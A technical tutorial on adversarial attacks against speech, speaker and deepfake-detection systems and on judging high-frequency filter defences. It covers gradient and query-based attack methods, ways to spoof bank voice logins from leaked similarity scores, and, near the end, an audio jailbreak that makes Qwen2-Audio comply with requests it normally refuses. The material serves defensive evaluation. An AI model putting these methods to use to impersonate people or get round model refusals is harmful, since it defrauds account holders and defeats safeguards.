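# Defending speech recognition, speaker recognition and deepfake speech detection against adversarial perturbations

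## Background: three speech systems and how a small change misleads them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a recording that an attacker computes to make a machine give a wrong output while a listener notices little or nothing. Such changes mislead speech recognisers, which turn speech into text; speaker recognisers, which decide who is speaking or whether a voice belongs to a claimed person; and deepfake detectors, which decide whether speech is real or synthetic. Researchers first studied the problem in image recognition. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) dates the first attacks made for audio to 2017, and defences followed soon after. One family of defences removes or restricts the high frequencies of the recording. Judging these defences requires knowing how each system reaches its output, how software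 represents sound, and how an attacker finds a harmful change.

### What the three systems take in and put out

All three systems take a waveform as input, which is a long list of numbers that tracks air pressure at the microphone. Each system extracts different information from it.

A current speech recogniser is largely a language model with an audio input. In the usual design, described in Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), an encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, an adapter converts them into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the audio and on the tokens before it. A perturbation that changes an early token therefore also changes the context for every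 later one. The system uses no threshold, since it always returns some text. Older recognisers work in more separate stages. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) builds its defence on the Kaldi toolkit, in which a neural network estimates which speech sound is present in each short slice of audio, and a search then finds the most probable sequence of words.

The standard measure for transcripts is the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, inserted and deleted, divided by the number of words in the correct text. If someone says "play the Beatles" and the transcript reads "unlock the front door", the transcript has two substituted words and one inserted word. The correct text has three words, so the word error rate is 100%.

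A speaker recogniser compresses a recording of any length into a fixed-length vector, the speaker embedding, which should depend on the voice and not on the words. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes three tasks that use this embedding. In closed-set identification, the system always picks the best match from a known group, even if the speaker is not in it. In verification, it compares the recording with one enrolled person and accepts or rejects the speaker's claim to be that person. In open-set identification, it finds the best match in the group, then rejects that match if its score is too low.

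The comparison is often simple. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, score two recordings by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their verifier reaches an equal error rate (explained below) of 0.35% on the standard VoxCeleb1-O test, using excerpts of only four seconds.

Deepfake detectors, also called spoofing countermeasures, look for traces of text-to-speech synthesis or of voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang (2024), in *Audio Anti-Spoofing Detection*, divide them into two designs. In one, a front end computes features of the sound and a classifier uses them to decide whether the speech is genuine. In the other, a single network makes this decision directly from the waveform, which avoids losing information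 through a fixed choice of features. Both designs usually output one number, and by common convention a higher number means the speech is more likely genuine.

The three systems discard different information, which matters for everything that follows. A speech recogniser should ignore who is talking. A speaker recogniser treats the differences between speech sounds as noise, as Chen and colleagues point out. A deepfake detector has little use for the words or the speaker's identity, and depends on details of the sound that the other two can do without.

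### From a score to a decision, and the equal error rate

A verifier or a detector makes a decision by comparing its score with a threshold. Suppose a deepfake detector accepts a recording as genuine if the score is at or above the threshold. It gives five genuine recordings the scores 4.1, 3.2, 2.6, 1.9 and 0.7, and five synthetic ones the scores 1.4, 0.5, −0.3, −1.1 and −2.0.

| Threshold | Genuine speech rejected | Synthetic speech accepted |
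|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 1 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 2 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Raising the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. The equal error rate (EER) is their shared value at the threshold where they are equal. Here it is 20%, at a threshold of 1. With a finite list of scores, the two rates may never be exactly equal. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) gives the usual remedy, which is to average the two rates at the threshold where they are closest.

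The EER is convenient because it sums up a system in one number without requiring a choice of threshold, but a deployed system needs a threshold. Engineers sometimes use the threshold at the EER point on a set of trial recordings, as in *Enkidu* (2025), or choose one based on how serious each kind of mistake is. *QBFF* (2026), for example, weights accepting a synthetic recording ten times as heavily as rejecting a genuine one.

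An attack can make a detector accept more synthetic recordings without changing its EER. Suppose an attacker perturbs the synthetic recording that scored 0.5 so that it scores 1.2. The deployed threshold is still 1, so the detector now accepts two of the five synthetic recordings instead of one. But recomputing the EER on the new scores moves the threshold to 1.3, where both error rates are still 20%.

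Something similar happens without an attacker. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) took a detector with an EER of 0.21% on its home benchmark and ran it on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. The EER rose to 11.2%, which is poor but perhaps tolerable. However, at the threshold that had given the 0.21% EER (4.97), the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech. They tested only one detector, so the size of the gap between the 11.2% and 78.7% figures may differ for others, but the gap itself follows from how the EER is defined.

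### How software represents a recording

A digital recording stores the waveform as samples taken at regular intervals. The most common sampling rate in this field is 16 kHz, or 16,000 samples per second. Files usually store each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, and software divides by 32,768 to get a scale from −1 to 1. A change of 0.002 on that scale, a figure that will come up often, is about 65 of the original steps.

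Audio sampled at 16 kHz contains no frequencies above 8 kHz. Capturing both the rise and the fall of a tone requires more than two samples per cycle. At 16 kHz, a 9 kHz tone gets fewer than two, and its samples are identical to those of a 7 kHz tone. Recording equipment therefore filters out everything above half the sampling rate (the Nyquist frequency) before sampling. In this literature, "high frequencies" usually means the upper part of the range from 0 to 8 kHz, which is well within human hearing.

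Most systems do not work on the bare samples. They first compute a short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which represents the recording as the strength of each frequency in successive short frames. A typical frame, with the settings in *MelT* (2026), is 400 samples long (25 milliseconds), and a new one starts every 160 samples (10 milliseconds). As McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, explain, the frames overlap because the software first fades each one out towards its edges, and without overlap the faded parts would go missing. For a frame of N samples x(n) and a fading curve w(n), the strength of frequency number k is

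X(k) = | Σ w(n) · x(n) · e^(−j2πkn/N) |, summed over n = 0, …, N − 1.

The formula multiplies the frame by a wave of a single frequency and adds up the products. These accumulate if the frame contains that frequency and mostly cancel otherwise. With 400 samples at 16 kHz, neighbouring frequencies are 40 Hz apart.

The next step is usually a filter bank, which merges these narrow frequencies into a smaller number of bands. The bands follow the mel scale, an approximation to human pitch perception:

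mel(f) = 2595 · log10(1 + f/700).

Mel bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. The mel formula gives the upper half of the range, from 4 to 8 kHz, only about a quarter of the bands. The logarithms of the energy in each band are the filter-bank features that many recognisers use. There are commonly 80 per frame, but Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR uses 128, according to *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026).

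Speech has much less energy at the high end of this range than at the low end. Engineers express the difference in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice* (Monson, Hunter and colleagues, 2014), a review of the evidence, puts the energy above 5 kHz about 20 to 40 dB below that of the low frequencies, or between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the power. The exceptions are consonants such as "s" and "f", which are mostly hiss. In one early study of three speakers, "s" peaked between 3 and 8 kHz, and "f" at around 8 to 9 kHz, partly beyond what 16 kHz audio can hold.

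In Bell Laboratories' telephone tests, listeners still understood speech with about 95% accuracy after a filter removed everything above 4 kHz, and telephone lines went on to carry only 300 to 3,400 Hz. Eisenhofer and colleagues place the human voice at roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz. Most of its energy lies in that range, but some lies above it. Monson and colleagues stress that early researchers found the higher frequencies unnecessary for intelligible speech but never showed them to be insignificant to listeners.

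### What counts as a small change

In symbols, the attacker replaces the recording x with

x' = x + d,

where d is the perturbation, one number for every sample. Without a limit on d the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could simply erase the recording and substitute another. The limit is the perturbation budget, here written ε, and researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways.

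The L-infinity limit caps the largest change to any single sample (max |d_i| ≤ ε), while the L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes (√(Σ d_i²) ≤ ε). For example, changing every sample by 0.002 in four seconds of audio, or 64,000 samples, gives a perturbation with an L2 size of about 0.5. A click of height 0.5 on one sample has the same L2 size, but it is 250 times larger than an L-infinity limit of 0.002 allows. An L-infinity limit therefore favours a faint change spread over the whole recording, while an L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change where it helps the attack most.

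Neither number is informative without the loudness of the speech, so papers also report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech divided by the power of the perturbation:

SNR = 10 · log10(P_x / P_d) = 20 · log10(‖x‖₂ / ‖d‖₂) dB.

A higher SNR means a weaker perturbation. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) attacked a speaker recogniser for which a perturbation limit of 0.002 corresponded to an SNR of about 30 dB, meaning that the speech had about a thousand times the power of the perturbation. Olivier and Raj instead fix the SNR and derive the limit for each recording from it, so a quiet recording gets a smaller limit than a loud one. One weakness of the SNR is that it weights all frequencies equally, although the ear is less sensitive at the extremes of its range and a loud tone hides fainter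 sounds near it. As a result, one perturbation can be much more noticeable to a listener than another with the same SNR.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, such as a garbled transcript or the wrong speaker. A targeted attack must produce one particular output. In an example from *DOMPTEUR*, the recogniser transcribes a recording of "Play the Beatles" as "Unlock the front door". Targeted attacks typically need somewhat larger perturbations, but these are still faint. Olivier and Raj cite SNRs of 30 to 40 dB for targeted attacks on an undefended speech recogniser. For a verifier or a deepfake detector, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one possible wrong answer.

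### How the attacker finds the change

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is low when the output is right and high when it is wrong. An attacker instead adjusts the recording to raise the loss. Both adjustments use the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each weight or audio sample would change the loss. Because the STFT and the filter bank are ordinary arithmetic, the attacker can trace the gradient back through them to the waveform.

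Starting from d₀ = 0, the attacker repeats the following step, in which f is the system, y the correct output, L the loss and α the step size:

d_(k+1) = clip( d_k + α · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(x + d_k), y ) ), −ε, +ε ).

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so every sample moves up or down by the same small amount α. The clip operation then pulls back any sample that has passed the limit ε. Jati's and Chen's teams both used ε = 0.002 and α = 0.0004, so a sample pushed the same way every time reaches its limit after five steps. For a targeted attack, y becomes the output the attacker wants and the plus sign in front of α becomes a minus, so that each step lowers the loss.

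Such tiny changes can have an effect because their contributions to the loss add up. For small d, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all samples, of the gradient times the change. If every change has the same sign as its gradient, all the terms are positive, whereas in random noise of the same strength most of them cancel. Over 64,000 samples with equally steep gradients, the coordinated change moves the loss about 250 times as far as random noise typically would. In a real network, the gradient shifts as the recording changes, so the attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

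Chen and colleagues tested a recogniser that used an older statistical model, a Gaussian mixture, and identified ten speakers with 99.8% accuracy. A single step of 0.002, the maximum change allowed, cut the accuracy to 42.3%, and ten smaller steps within the same limit cut it to 0%. The ten-step perturbation was also quieter, with an SNR of 32.8 dB against 28.5 dB, because it did not push every sample to the limit. Jati and colleagues attacked a neural network that told 251 speakers apart, and their strongest attacks reduced its accuracy from 94% to 0%.

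High-frequency defences are based on the idea that much of a perturbation's energy is in the upper part of the spectrum, while the speech that the system needs is lower down. If so, a defender can weaken the attack with little effect on normal performance by filtering out the upper frequencies or training the system to work without them.

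## Describe the attacker the system must withstand

The same filter can look excellent or worthless, depending on which attack the tester runs. A defender therefore starts by writing down an attack model, which fixes four things: what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, how much the attacker may change, and by what route the sound reaches the system. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, give a compact version for speaker verification. Let f(e, x) be the score that compares a new recording x with the enrolled recording e, and let τ be the threshold for acceptance. The attacker looks for a perturbation d such that

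f(e, o(x)) < τ, f(e, o(x + d)) ≥ τ, and |d_i| < ε for every sample i.

The function o represents how the sound changes on its way to the system. It leaves a digital file unchanged, but when the sound is played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, it adds distortion from both devices and the echo of the room. The attacker's knowledge determines how they can search for d, although it does not appear in the formula.

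### The four choices and their effect on a test

Defences tend to look better against targeted attacks than untargeted ones. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as phrases of their choice. According to *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019), adding random noise too faint to hear stops most of these examples from producing the chosen phrase. A defence can therefore score well by preventing the exact phrase, even if the transcript is still wrong. Chen and colleagues tested their defences for speaker recognition only against untargeted attacks, because those are harder to defeat.

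The description should cover what the attacker knows about both the model and the defence. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, which may be scores or just "accept" and "reject". *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (Das, Tian and colleagues, 2020) adds a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows, for example, which features the system computes but not the trained model. Any of these attackers may also know the defence. A non-adaptive test, in which the attack doesn't account for the defence, gives little evidence that a filter works, because an attacker who knows the cutoff can compute the gradient through the filter.

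A defence also looks stronger than it is when the attacker in the test knows little about the model. Wang and colleagues attacked four speaker verifiers with a perturbation limit of 0.01. Every attack succeeded on the model it was computed for, but the same recordings succeeded between 11.2% and 78.2% of the time on the other three. At the lowest of these rates, a defence that did nothing would appear to stop almost 89% of the attacks. Attackers can narrow the gap by computing one perturbation against several models at once. This raised the success rate against ECAPA, one of the four verifiers, from at most 56.7% to 70.3%.

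The limit on the perturbation's size affects some defences more than others. Rounding off the samples or adding random noise works only while the perturbation is small relative to the rounding step or the noise. Wang's limit of 0.01 allows a perturbation 14 dB louder than the 0.002 common in speaker recognition. The way size is measured also matters. Chen and colleagues found that defences acting on the waveform sample by sample often did best under an L-infinity limit, while defences acting on the computed features often did best against attacks that minimise the L2 size. Carlini and Wagner instead capped the perturbation's loudness in decibels, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains.

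The route that audio takes to the system can weaken an attack. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes a white-box attack on speaker verification that succeeded 98% of the time in digital simulation and 50% of the time through a loudspeaker. Wang and colleagues reduced the loss from playback by training a neural network to imitate particular pairs of loudspeakers and phones, and including it in the attack. This raised the success rate after playback by 17.8 percentage points on average, and they report at least 33.5% success over the air. They placed the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker in a soundproof studio, which favoured the attacker.

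A traditional telephone line removes whatever part of the perturbation lies outside its narrow band, so applying a filter with the same passband afterward adds almost no protection. Someone testing the filter on such a line could easily attribute the line's effect to the filter.

### How the main attacks find a perturbation

The simplest additive attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient once and moves every sample by the full limit:

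d = ε · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(x), y ) ).

This takes little compute, but it assumes that the gradient keeps its direction all the way to the limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterated attack from the background section, recomputes the gradient after each small step. PGD normally keeps raising the loss after the output is wrong, but a tester can stop it at the first success, as Wang and colleagues did.

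The Carlini-Wagner attack, in its usual form, has no fixed limit and makes the perturbation as small as it can. For a system that identifies speakers, let S_i be the score of speaker i and t the true speaker. The attack minimises

‖d‖₂² + c · max( S_t(x + d) − max_{i≠t} S_i(x + d), −κ ).

The term multiplied by c falls as a wrong speaker's score approaches and then passes the true speaker's. It stops falling once the wrong speaker leads by κ, the confidence margin the attacker chooses. After that, the attack can only improve by shrinking the perturbation. The constant c balances fooling the system against keeping the perturbation small, and the attack tries several values of it. The formula needs a list of competing scores, which a transcript of variable length does not provide. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) therefore substitutes the loss of the whole transcript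 when it runs this attack on speech recognisers.

All three attacks need gradients. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, removed that requirement with FAKEBOB, which uses only the decisions and scores that a speaker recogniser returns. It estimates the gradient by natural evolution strategies (NES). At each step, it submits m copies of the current recording, each with different faint noise, and combines the results:

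gradient ≈ (1 / (m·σ)) · Σ g(x + σ·u_j) · u_j, summed over j = 1, …, m.

Here u_j is a random noise pattern, σ is its strength and g is the attacker's loss. The patterns come in pairs, u and −u, so each pair contributes u multiplied by the difference between its two losses. Patterns that change the score more therefore get more weight. FAKEBOB then takes small clipped steps, as PGD does.

For a verifier, the loss is max(τ − S(x), −κ), but the attacker does not know the acceptance threshold τ. FAKEBOB first estimates it by raising an impostor's score in stages until the system accepts, then using the score at that point. In one test, the estimate was 1.47 and the true threshold was 1.45.

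With perturbations limited to 0.002, FAKEBOB succeeded in 99% of targeted attacks on two open-source systems for open-set identification. At 50 queries per step, it averaged about 4,300 queries on one system and 1,900 on the other. The test used only five target speakers and four impostors, and at the thresholds used, the systems also accepted roughly one in ten ordinary impostors.

### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

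An attack that stops as soon as the output changes leaves the recording just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where any disturbance may push it back. The table shows the size of this effect in the 2022 comparison by Chen and colleagues. It gives how far the wrong speaker's score exceeds the true speaker's on average, and the recogniser's accuracy with and without a simple defence that replaces each sample with the mean of its neighbours. On ordinary recordings, accuracy with this smoothing is 98.1%.

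| Attack | SNR (dB) | Lead of the wrong speaker | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 53.0 | 1.1 | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 47.1 | 11.3 | 0% | 65.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 20 | 42.1 | 21.3 | 0% | 20.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 0% | 0% |
| FAKEBOB | 31.4 | 0.1 | 19.8% | 47.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 32.8 | 45.9 | 0% | 0% |

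FAKEBOB and PGD add perturbations of similar loudness, but PGD pushes the audio much further past the decision boundary. With AMR, a speech codec from mobile telephony, accuracy is 94.2% under FAKEBOB but 6.4% under ten-step PGD, a wider gap than with smoothing. Testing AMR only against FAKEBOB would therefore make it look like a sufficient defense.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the true speaker leads by 10 on the original recording, and a defence removes a quarter of the perturbation's effect on the scores. An attack with κ = 0 shifts the scores by just over 10. The defence leaves about 7.5 of that shift, so the true speaker wins again. With κ = 20, the shift is 30 and the defence leaves 22.5, so the attack still works. If the original lead is m and the defence removes a fraction r of the shift, the attack works whenever κ exceeds m·r/(1 − r), which is about 3.3 here. With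 real recognisers, a defence does not remove the same fraction of every shift, but the table shows the same pattern.

Moving further from the decision boundary makes the Carlini-Wagner perturbation louder, by more than 22 dB between κ = 0 and κ = 50. PGD, however, gets a lead of 45.9 without exceeding the usual limit of 0.002, so a defender cannot count on the added loudness to keep the attacker near the boundary.

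### Access that attackers can realistically get

Few attackers have the weights of a bank's speaker verifier. Work from 2026 suggests that they may not need them.

*Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has no recording of the victim and, of the verifier's internals, knows only how it compares embeddings. The attacker can submit speech under the victim's name and see the similarity score. Hwang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because cloud services often return scores so that customers can set their own thresholds, and an app may receive the score even if its screen shows only "accepted" or "rejected".

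FAKEBOB needs thousands of queries because it searches over raw audio samples, and three seconds of audio contain 48,000 of them. Hwang and colleagues search over voices instead. They retrained a text-to-speech model to take a speaker embedding and speak a fixed sentence in a voice with nearly the same embedding. They also trained it to preserve the similarities between different voices, which helps the attack work on a verifier that the attacker has never seen. The attack then uses NES to adjust the model's input embedding rather than the waveform.

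This attack succeeded every time on five recent verifiers, with 100 target recordings each. At the equal-error-rate threshold, it took about 300 queries on average, compared with 6,300 for a search among samples. At a stricter threshold, the averages were 800 and 13,600.

Their other attack uses 50 queries, all prepared in advance. Different speaker recognisers arrange voices in similar ways, so each score from the target gives one approximate linear equation for the victim's embedding in the attacker's own recogniser. The attacker solves the 50 equations to estimate this embedding, and the text-to-speech model turns the estimate into a single recording. The recording passed 62% to 92% of the time at the equal-error threshold, depending on the verifier, and 17% to 60% at the stricter one.

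These are not adversarial perturbations in the strict sense, because there is no original recording and no limit on the change. A filter designed to remove perturbations therefore has nothing in particular to remove. A deepfake detector is the more natural defence, but in a brief trial, the one detector tested flagged the attack's speech less often than speech from the unmodified text-to-speech model. Hwang and colleagues do not treat that trial as a systematic evaluation. They also could not get permission to test commercial services, so all their numbers come from publicly available models.

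Speech recognisers are vulnerable because developers commonly fine-tune a public model (train it further) on private data. Nafez and colleagues assume an attacker who has the public model and never queries the private one. They fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, on about 30 hours of speech in each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then computed untargeted perturbations on the public models, with an SNR of at least 27 dB, and tested them unchanged on the fine-tuned versions. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

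In a separate Polish experiment, increasing the private fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the error rate under attack by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82%. Fine-tuned models start from the public weights and evidently keep most of their weaknesses, so they are much easier to attack than the unrelated speaker verifiers in Wang's transfer tests. However, the experiments measure garbled transcripts and do not show that an attacker could make a private model output a chosen command.

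Nafez and colleagues' defence, also called TransferBreaker, fine-tunes the private model partly on perturbations computed against the public one, which lowers the average error rate under attack to 27.8%. But an attacker who knows the procedure can apply it to other data and attack the resulting model instead of the public one, without any access to the private model. For the Polish version of MMS, a multilingual recogniser, this knowledge raised the error rate from 17.2% under the original attack to 37.2%.

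### Matching one voice or crossing one boundary

To fool a speaker verifier, the attacker must come close to one enrolled voice, usually without seeing its embedding. The difficulty depends on the starting voice. FAKEBOB needed more steps and succeeded less often when it started from a speaker of a different gender than the target. The attacker must also start over for each new victim.

A deepfake detector uses a single boundary between real and synthetic speech for every customer. One change may therefore work for many synthetic recordings, which is the idea behind Malafide, an attack that uses a filter instead of added noise. The attacker also makes the recording, so there is no particular original to preserve. If one version fails on the attacker's own copy of a detector, the attacker can synthesise the sentence again with other settings or another program. A tight limit on the perturbation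 is harder to justify here, because the speech only has to sound natural and no listener will compare it with an original.

In practice, speaker verifiers and deepfake detectors often work together, and a recording must then pass both. In 2020, Das and colleagues found no published adversarial attack on such a combination. If a synthetic copy of the victim's voice already passes the verifier, the attacker only has to get it past the detector without losing the resemblance.

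### An attack model for a bank's voice login

Suppose a bank lets customers log in by voice, in its app or over the phone, and runs both a speaker verifier and a deepfake detector. Its attack model might look like this.

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Log in as one particular customer, with a recording that passes both systems |
| Knowledge of the models | The public models on which the bank built its systems, but not the bank's own weights; a white-box test as the worst case |
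| Knowledge of the defence | Complete, including the cutoff of any filter |
| Feedback | Accept or reject over the phone, five attempts a day; similarity scores through the app, up to 1,000 |
| Limit on the change | First 0.002 per sample, for comparison with published results; then none, as long as the speech sounds natural |
| Route | A digital file through the app, a phone line, and a loudspeaker held to a phone |
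| Measure of success | Share of recordings that pass both systems at the thresholds in actual use |

The bank should assume that the attacker knows the cutoff, because it is a single number and an attacker can try a few likely values. The second limit is there because no person listens to an automated login, so the attacker doesn't have to keep the change small. The allowance of 1,000 scores is slightly above the average that Hwang's NES attack needed at the stricter threshold.

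That last entry is also the easiest to change. If the bank stops sending scores to the app, both of Hwang's attacks lose the information they depend on. In the comparison by Hwang and colleagues, an earlier attack that used only decisions needed at least 10,000 queries, which would take more than five years at five attempts a day. Attacks computed on a public model and transferred to the bank's would still be possible, because they need no feedback.

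## Check whether the perturbation lies in the high frequencies

A low-pass filter defense assumes that the perturbation lies in the high frequencies, which a defender who knows the attacker can test. The claim that perturbations are a high-frequency problem can mean three different things in the literature, and evidence for one may count against another. The names in this table are not standard.

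| Claim | Meaning | Defence that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Most of the perturbation's energy is in the high band | A low-pass filter that is supposed to remove most of the perturbation |
| Contrast | The energy has an even spread, but it stands out in the high band because speech is weak there | An alarm that reacts to unexpected high-frequency energy |
| Sensitivity | A change in the high band affects the output more than an equal change elsewhere | Retraining the model without the high band |

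Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021) treat these claims as one in *FIRM*. Their detector compares a speech recogniser's transcripts with and without a low-pass filter, and they justify it by saying that existing attacks rely heavily on high frequencies. But the spectra they publish don't show perturbations concentrated there. A perturbation with an L-infinity limit is spread nearly evenly over time and frequency, like background noise. Another, computed with a model of human hearing, roughly follows the shape of the speech, although a substantial part of it is also at high frequencies.

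### An even spread, and what a filter removes from it

A first guess is that the common attacks spread their energy evenly across frequencies. FGSM and each step of PGD move every sample up or down by the same amount. If the directions change from sample to sample with little pattern, the perturbation resembles white noise, which has equal energy at every frequency. Any regularity in the gradient will make the spectrum less even.

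Chen (2022), in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, found that a FAKEBOB perturbation was spread across frequencies like noise, though the spectrogram covers only one recording. Earlier work on images, *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019), averaged the spectra of 5,000 images and of the PGD perturbations computed for them. The images had most of their energy at low frequencies, while the perturbations' energy was spread almost evenly across frequencies.

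Some defences assume that the perturbation's energy is uniform across the STFT. One is the speaker verification detector in *LMD* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which masks the parts of a recording that carry little information about the speaker. An earlier detector that it improves on makes the same assumption.

There is better evidence that the perturbation stands out against the speech at high frequencies. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (Nielsen and Tan, 2022) plots the average spectrum of one sentence, "I don't know you from Adam", before and after a Carlini-Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, along with the average absolute difference between the two versions. The difference is conspicuous at high frequencies, but the paper attributes this to speech being weak there and calls the perturbation "relatively" more prominent.

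One sentence is weak evidence, but their detection experiments support the same conclusion. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random attacked recording above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. Features from an ordinary mel filter bank gave an AUC of 0.941 on white-box attacks. Reversing the filter bank, so that its narrow bands were at the top of the frequency range, raised this to 0.980. With the ordinary features, detection also worked better on the pauses (0.970) than on the speech (0.833). The perturbation seems to be easier to detect at the times and frequencies where the speech is weak.

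If the perturbation's energy is spread evenly from 0 to 8 kHz, an ideal low-pass filter with a cutoff of c kHz keeps c/8 of it, which weakens the perturbation by 10 · log10(8/c) dB.

| Cutoff | Share of the perturbation removed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 kHz | 12.5% | 0.6 dB |
| 5 kHz | 37.5% | 2.0 dB |
| 4 kHz | 50% | 3.0 dB |
| 2 kHz | 75% | 6.0 dB |
| 1 kHz | 87.5% | 9.0 dB |

A 3 dB reduction is small. An attacker can offset it by raising the limit on the perturbation from 0.002 to about 0.0028 per sample, which is still far below the 0.01 in Wang's attacks on speaker verifiers. The 3 dB is also an average over the whole frequency range. The filter doesn't change the perturbation below 4 kHz, where most of the mel bands are.

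The same perturbation can still be easy to notice at the top of the range. Suppose the speech has a power of 1,000 units and the perturbation 1 unit, for an SNR of 30 dB. If the speech above 5 kHz is 20 to 40 dB weaker than the rest, it has between 10 and 0.1 units there, while the evenly spread perturbation has 0.375. The SNR is then between 14 and −6 dB above 5 kHz, compared with about 32 dB below it. An evenly spread perturbation is therefore easier to detect above 5 kHz, but filtering out that band would remove only 37.5% of the perturbation's power.

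### Measured perturbations lean towards the low frequencies

Two studies from 2026 measured the perturbation's energy in each frequency band, and both contradict the claim that it is concentrated in the high frequencies. Both studies attacked language models that take audio as input, so the figures may not apply exactly to a speaker verifier or a deepfake detector.

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis et al., 2026) compared two ways of computing a perturbation. One, an attack on the waveform, put 70.1% of the perturbation's energy below 4 kHz, where an even spread would put at most half. By the arithmetic above, a 4 kHz low-pass filter would weaken this perturbation by only 1.5 dB.

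The other attack changed the internal representation of a neural audio codec (a network that compresses sound) and let the codec turn the result back into a waveform. This put 88.4% of the perturbation's energy below 4 kHz, so the filter's gain is about 0.5 dB. This is mostly because the codec produces very little above 4 kHz when its internal representation changes. Random changes to the representation also put 92% to 93% of their energy below 4 kHz. The attack itself moved more of the energy below 400 Hz, 42% compared with 21% for the random changes.

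The other study, *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), audited one attack on the model Qwen2-Audio. Frequencies below 1 kHz had 23% of the perturbation's energy, almost twice the 12.5% they would have if the energy were spread evenly. The band from 5.6 to 8 kHz had 24%, more than any other band in the audit, because it is wide, covering 30% of the frequency range. A bar chart of energy by mel band can therefore make a perturbation look concentrated in the high frequencies even when they have less energy per hertz.

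### A band's energy and its effect on the output

Energy shares and spectrograms describe the perturbation rather than the model's response to it, so they cannot confirm or refute the sensitivity claim. In image recognition, the frequencies that models are vulnerable to depend on the data. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that models trained on the small images of CIFAR-10 were vulnerable to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, while those trained on Tiny ImageNet were vulnerable mainly to low-frequency perturbations.

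The Qwen2-Audio audit is the closest thing to a direct test on speech. The attack makes the model comply with spoken requests that it normally refuses, by adding at most 0.01 to each sample. It succeeded on 76.7% of 520 requests, compared with 0.8% without the perturbation. Chen, Kim and colleagues then took the STFT of the perturbation alone, set one frequency band to zero, converted the rest back to a waveform and added it to the original speech.

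| Band removed from the perturbation | Share of its energy | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–344 Hz | 10.0% | 24% |
| 382–725 Hz | 8.9% | 17% |
| 764–1,117 Hz | 7.2% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 Hz | 10.1% | 14% |
| 1,722–2,455 Hz | 10.5% | 11% |
| 2,554–3,640 Hz | 14.6% | 7% |
| 3,786–5,396 Hz | 14.7% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz | 24.2% | 5% |

Removing the lowest band took away 10% of the energy, less than half a decibel, but cut the success rate from 77% to 24%. Removing bands with more energy generally lowered the success rate more, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but a band's energy was a poor guide to the size of the drop.

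Removing a band changes the perturbation more than turning the whole perturbation down by the same energy. If the band has a share e of the energy, removing it changes the perturbation by √e of its L2 size, while turning the perturbation down changes it by only 1 − √(1 − e). For a share of 10%, these are 32% and 5%. In the audit, the attack's success rate stayed between 75% and 79% when the perturbation was turned down, though with a different language model as judge. A fairer comparison removed the same energy from scattered points of the STFT. This weakened the attack less than removing an unbroken band, especially at low frequencies, so the pattern of removal matters too.

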